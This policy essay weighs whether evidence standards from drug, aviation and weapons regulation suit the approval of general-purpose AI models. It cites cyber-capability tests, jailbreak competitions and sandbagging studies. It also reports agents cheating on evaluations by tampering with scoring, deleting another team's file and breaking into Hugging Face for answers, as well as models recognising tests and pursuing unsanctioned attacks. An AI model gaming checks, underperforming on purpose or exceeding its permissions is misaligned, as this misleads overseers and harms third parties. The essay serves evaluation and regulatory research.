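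Two reviews cost more than one, and each reviewer may assume that the other has checked something neither has. The hospital's reviewer might assume that the developer had tested the agent against hostile instructions hidden in patient records, when the developer had tested only for those hidden in web pages. The approval of the model should therefore state what the reviewer did not test, and the application reviewer should have the power to demand missing information. Small suppliers would still find this difficult, so regulators would need to let them reuse the developer's evidence where it applied.

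### Who pays for a wrong decision

Reviewers can wrongly approve a dangerous product or wrongly refuse a safe one, and the people who decide rarely bear the harm. If a state approves an indiscriminate weapon, foreign civilians may die. If it refuses a lawful one, its own soldiers may have to fight without it. Patients suffer from both errors in drug approval. A wrongly certified aircraft can kill passengers, while a wrongful refusal hurts the manufacturer and the airlines that wanted the aircraft. In export control, a bad sale may harm people abroad, and exporters lose business when officials block a harmless one.

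Much of the harm from wrongly approving an AI model could fall on people who never used it, such as patients at a hospital that criminals attack using the model. These people can't protect themselves by reading a label or choosing another product, which is a strong reason not to leave the approval decision entirely to the developer and its customers.

The June shutdown may have been a wrongful refusal. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the result, later found that every model it tested could produce the one demonstration of an attack in the jailbreak report. If that is right, cutting off customers around the world from both models for 18 days did little for security.

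R Street's *Model Panic* argues that the shutdown also helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight models. The timing of Z.ai's release is weak evidence for this, since the company must have built its model before the order. A better measure would be how many customers switched and did not come back after Fable returned.

Officials could correct the June decision in less than three weeks, and they could quickly shut down a hosted model they had wrongly approved. If a developer asked to publish a model's weights, officials could later reverse a refusal but not an approval. It is therefore reasonable to demand more evidence before publication than before hosted release, provided the reviewer has to give reasons and set a date for reconsidering a refusal.

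## Which evidence standards carry over to general-purpose models

Requiring more evidence before a developer publishes a model's weights helps only if the evidence bears on what could go wrong. The older regimes accept many kinds of evidence, from the measured accuracy of a machine tool to reports from patients years after approval. Each kind is useful because of some property of the product, and general-purpose models often lack that property. Drug trials, for instance, work partly because every patient takes the same molecule.

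The simplest standard is a technical threshold, which works when the measured feature makes the product dangerous or at least tracks the danger. Accuracy meets that condition for machine tools, but training compute meets it poorly as training methods improve. A regulator can still use compute to choose which models to test, provided it can also require tests of a smaller model that looks dangerous.

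### A network with no planted way in

A reviewer can also give a model a dangerous task and see whether it succeeds. This works if the task resembles the real danger and the reviewer can tell how the model completed it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published the results of a demanding test on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network without human help. Unlike an earlier AISI test, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for models to find, and its security was stronger. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

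| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No success | No success |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both Astra models. That rating is for models that can, among other things, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

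Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error in the test gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching it, and it was smaller than most corporate networks. The results therefore don't show that the models could get in from outside or avoid detection.

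AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This was the right test for a decision about publishing weights, because anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards. A reviewer deciding on a hosted release would also need to know how well the safeguards resist attempts to bypass them.

Passing a test proves a capability only if the model did so without cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a set of hacking exercises and checked how they reached each answer. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Excluding those passes, the success rate was 26.1%. Stern warnings reduced the cheating but did not end it. In Zero Energy, AISI used a new range and kept the internet off, so the models had no published solution to find.

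Cheating on a hacking test can be evidence of hacking ability. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The examiner should have thrown out any score they got that way, but a regulator would learn more about the agents' hacking ability from the break-in than from the score.

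### What a failed test leaves open

GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, but AISI notes that it might have done so with more time, more computation or different instructions. A few failures are also weak evidence that an attacker who can keep trying would fail. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts. It would have a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of failing 12 times in a row, but about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per attempt, the 60 attempts would cost about $10,000.

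AISI's earlier tests show how quickly a failed test can become outdated as evidence of a model's limits. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had tried a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network ten times and completed it three times. A newer version succeeded six times out of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also broke into a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A regulator who had approved the model because it failed the industrial test would have needed to reverse that decision after the update.

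Scores depend on what testers let a model use, even if the model isn't updated. AISI has found that raising the limit on computation during a test changes measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a hacking test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which Claude Mythos scored 80 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46. According to the headline, adding cheap software erased the ranking.

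Such differences could decide whether a law applies. If a law set a limit of 90% on some test, a model that scored 70% with standard tools and 100% with tools adapted for it would exceed the limit only when tested with the adapted tools.

To argue that a model lacks an ability, a developer must show that the testers tried at least as hard to elicit it as a capable attacker would. That is difficult but possible for a hosted model, whose use the developer can restrict. It is much harder for published weights, because attackers could spend years fine-tuning the model and building tools that did not exist when the developer tested it.

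### A legal threshold for hacking

Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat argues in Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) that hacking ability is testable enough for a mandatory threshold, because testers can check whether a software flaw exists and whether the model exploits it. She considers these questions far less contested than whether a model could help build a biological weapon. In her view, President Trump's June order laid the technical groundwork for a binding regime, and only the political decision to adopt one is missing.

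Examiners can score hacking objectively, and nobody disputes that the two Astra models got into Zero Energy. But an objective score doesn't determine where legislators should put the threshold. Irregular, a company that also tests models for hacking, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of its "Hard" challenges and none of its "Elite" ones, which involve real software and hardware. The same model beat AISI's hardest network in every completed run. It would exceed a threshold based on Zero Energy but not one based on the Elite challenges.

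The threshold would also need frequent revision. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for much longer, but both Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. A law could name the danger and let an agency update the test, but that agency would need skilled staff. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the Trump administration has cut a third of the staff at CISA, one of the agencies responsible for the June order's tests.

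A threshold would work best as a reason to impose conditions. If a model breaks into a hardened network, a regulator has good evidence for restricting who can use it or blocking publication of its weights. A ban would be harder to justify, since the same ability helps defenders find flaws in their own systems. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users. If a model fails to break in, the result supports a much weaker conclusion, so the law shouldn't treat it as clearance. Within those limits, Olaizola Rosenblat's claim is sound.

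### Biology and loss of control

An examiner can let a model attack a simulated network. Ethics rules out letting people try to make a dangerous virus, so biological tests use substitutes, such as exam questions or harmless laboratory work, and the examiner must judge how well success on the substitute predicts success at the real task.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a controlled trial of a kind familiar to drug reviewers. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that stood in for part of the process of producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks. The estimated effect on a typical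 task ranged from a moderate reduction in success to more than a doubling, so the trial couldn't rule out a worrying amount of help from AI.

The trial ran from June to August 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time the results appeared. A drug stays the same through years of study, but a regulator who waited for a large laboratory trial of a model might get the results when few people still used it.

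Biological safeguards can also weaken after a test. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but fine-tuning might undo it. A good result on the published version might therefore be weak evidence about a version that someone else has retrained.

Loss of control is even harder to assess, because the reviewer needs to know what a model will do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. A model may be able to break into a computer but never do so without permission. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). The incident proved that this behaviour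 was possible, which thousands of uneventful runs would not have ruled out.

### Three thousand clean runs

Drug regulators accept some uncertainty because they can measure it. Carpenter and Ezell note that harms usually appear in trials often enough for large-sample statistics to apply. To use the same approach, an AI reviewer would need a clear definition of failure, independent runs, and test tasks that resemble the work people will give the model.

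Suppose a model completes 3,000 test tasks without a serious error. By the rule of three, which drug reviewers use for trials in which a harm never appears, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is

3/3,000 = 0.1%

A failure rate of 0.1% would be excellent for most products, but if customers give the model 10 million tasks a day, it means 10,000 failures a day. To show that the model fails no more than once a day, the developer would need 30 million runs without a failure. If each run cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000 and 30 million would cost about $5 billion. Simple tasks would cost far less, but serious failures may be most likely in long, complicated ones.

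The bound also assumes independent runs. If a tester runs 30 tasks 100 times each, the 3,000 runs give good information about those 30 tasks but little about others.

Testing alone cannot show that a model or an aircraft meets a target as strict as aviation's one-in-a-billion failure rate. Aircraft engineers can calculate a failure rate from independent parts, but nobody can yet do this for a model. A reviewer could set a maximum failure rate for a narrow product, such as a hospital's dosing tool. The reviewer could decide in advance which dosing errors count as serious, and the test could draw on the hospital's own patient records.

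### When real use stops resembling the test

If a model completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, a reviewer can calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. That bound applies only to tasks like those in the test, and hostile users deliberately choose different tasks.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from the AI security company Gray Swan, includes figures from competitions in which people try to get past models' safeguards. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 157,308 of those messages (2.8%) succeeded. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 messages would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Some participants may have sent only a few messages, but the pattern suggests a minority found methods that worked repeatedly.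 An average over all users would understate the danger from that minority.

Hostile users can also share what they learn. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks (methods that work across many requests) even against the best-defended systems. Once such a method spreads, failures no longer occur at a steady rate, and a model that passed every test could fail thousands of times the next day with the same weights.

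Ordinary uses change too, and a model that behaves well alone may behave badly in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could cheat to pass an automatic check on their work. When they knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, a third cheated before any teammate had submitted anything. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer who had tested only single agents would have a poor idea of what might happen when a customer connected hundreds of them.

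The model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. In April 2026 AISI described an agent in a closed test environment that worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed some of AISI's recent research activities.

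Recognising a test matters if it changes how the model behaves. The model might hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or follow rules it would break elsewhere. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the safety company Apollo Research saw GPT-5.6 Sol try to game one of its tests for sandbagging. In about 70% of the samples where it did so, the model was entirely wrong about what the test measured. That is only slightly reassuring, because a model that changes its behaviour because of a wrong guess still produces a misleading score.

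In December 2025 AISI published the results of a game that tested ten ways to detect sandbagging. One team trained some models to underperform, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Further training on the tested tasks was a promising way to bring out hidden ability, but it requires deeper access than an outside examiner usually gets.

Asking a model what it did is not enough, so examiners also need to read the record of its actions. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports AISI's results from 475 runs of each model on cyber tasks. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. AISI found that when asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

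### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In early December 2026, Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary to finish the job. In one case, an agent that was asked to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using.

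Cheating rates range from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

These figures are good evidence that the models differ. Each of the 25 scenarios contributes at most 4 percentage points to the average, so Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of them. Neither chance nor one odd scenario can explain the gap between it and GPT-6.2 Astra. But the 3.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could come from a single scenario, so it gives a buyer little reason to choose one over the other.

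A low average can also hide a concentrated weakness. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8% across all 25. If that scenario involved deleting other people's files, a customer who used the model to manage storage would face a rate closer to 20%.

The rates also don't predict how often a model cheats in ordinary work. Gray Swan chose situations that might lead an agent to cheat, and customers' tasks may do so less often or in different ways. Even if a model never cheated in 25 situations drawn at random from real work, it might still cheat in about 11% of the kinds of situation customers encounter. A regulator could reasonably use these results to order more tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash or to require human checks on its work, but they would not justify certifying that GPT-6.2 Astra fails less than 1% of the time.

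### Safety cases and process audits

The closest AI counterpart to aviation's documented development process is a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

In November 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. The developer starts with the claim that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into smaller claims:

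1. The developer has identified the main ways an attacker could use the model.
2. A set of test tasks represents each of those ways.
3. The testers gave the model suitable tools, instructions and computation.
4. The results are low enough to support the main claim.

If the template were applied to the Zero Energy results, the arguments for the two Astra models would fail at the last step. GPT-5.6 Sol's developer could cite the model's failures as evidence for that step, but would still have to defend the third step, because AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time.

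In a safety case, a developer can also concede that a model is dangerous and argue that its safeguards are good enough. In AISI's example from May 2025, a hypothetical developer hires people to attack the safeguards and measures how much effort an attack takes. The developer uses this to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up, and therefore how much harm the safeguards prevent. After release, the developer repeats the attacks and updates the estimate. The measured effort is evidence, but the developer largely has to guess how many attackers there will be and how persistent they will be.

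Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applied a similar method to a real model, Claude Opus 4. The company argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. It called the remaining risk very low but not completely negligible. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed with the overall assessment but disputed parts of the argument. Such a disagreement is more useful to a reviewer than a single score because it shows what to test next.

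A process audit checks whether a company did what it said. An auditor can find out whether the company tested the same version that it released, who could reach the weights, and whether managers overruled a warning from the safety team. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI can be verified and independently audited. California's law partly depends on such checks, and *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on that law, calls for stronger evaluators to do them.

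This kind of audit provides less evidence about a model than about aircraft software. An auditor can't trace requirements to particular weights, and there is no long service record linking careful development to safe models.

Critics can object that safety cases and audits only certify paperwork. For example, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, about a year after the manufacturer had finished a safety case for the fleet. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had become a box-ticking exercise because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. Many hazards were still unresolved when the manufacturer handed over its work. The inquiry concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk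 and prevented the deaths.

AI developers have similar incentives. The company writing the safety case wants to release the model and chooses which dangers to discuss. It also knows more about the model than the reader does. A long document can make a weak assumption either easier or harder for that reader to spot.

The objection is a reason for regulators to change how they use safety cases, but not to abandon them. A regulator could pay an independent team to argue that the model is unsafe, refuse any case with an unresolved severe hazard, and repeat the most important tests. A written argument also records which assumptions, if they prove false, should lead the regulator to reopen its decision. But a safety case can be no stronger than its evidence. When the tests are weak, it can still show a reviewer clearly what remains unknown, but that doesn't make the model safer.

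### Expected use and reports after release

Weapons reviewers rely on experts to judge how an army will normally use a weapon. Applying that standard to a general-purpose model would require knowing who uses it and how they normally use it. Developers of hosted models have some of this information in their records. Outsiders can also study use, as AISI did when it analyzed 177,000 tools built for AI agents. But such studies describe current uses, which a new tool can quickly change.

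Experts are more useful when the reviewer asks them how a particular harm might happen. A security specialist can explain the steps of an attack on a power company and say where a model would save the attacker time, but has no special insight into what else millions of customers might do with the model. Expert judgement can help reviewers choose tests for a specific danger, but it can't replace those tests.

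Reports made after a model's release can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, including destructive actions and unauthorised access. An AI classifier rated 121 of them, or 3.4%, as severe. The collectors have not verified the reports, and nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident, so a regulator can't calculate a failure rate from them but can use them to decide what to look for.

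A developer that hosts its own model knows roughly how many tasks customers run, so it can calculate failure rates, investigate serious reports and correct the model. Once it publishes the weights, it no longer knows how many tasks are run and cannot correct every copy. Monitoring is suited to frequent, limited failures, but it is a poor defence against a harm so large that the first case would be a disaster.

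### A verdict on each standard

In the table, a standard "transfers" if a regulator could apply it to a general-purpose model now. It transfers "for named hazards only" if the regulator must first name the harm the evidence concerns.

| Standard | What would have to be true of the model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Technical threshold | A measurable feature tracks the danger | Transfers, as a way to choose which models to test |
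| Demonstrated capability on a set task | The task resembles the danger, and success is honest | Transfers for named hazards only: well for hacking, less well for biology, poorly for loss of control. It can justify a refusal but not a clearance |
| Statistical trial | The model stays the same, and test users and tasks resemble real ones | Transfers for named hazards only, if the trial finishes before the model is obsolete |
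| Failure-probability target | Failures are definable, real tasks match the test, and any backups fail independently | Does not transfer yet |
| Sound development process | Auditors can check the company's claims, and good practice leads to safe models | Transfers as a check on the company. The link to safe models is still unproved |
| Expert judgement of expected use | Experts can predict who will use the model and how | Transfers for named hazards only |
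| Monitoring after release | Someone can count uses, trace failures and correct the model | Transfers for hosted models, but not for published weights |
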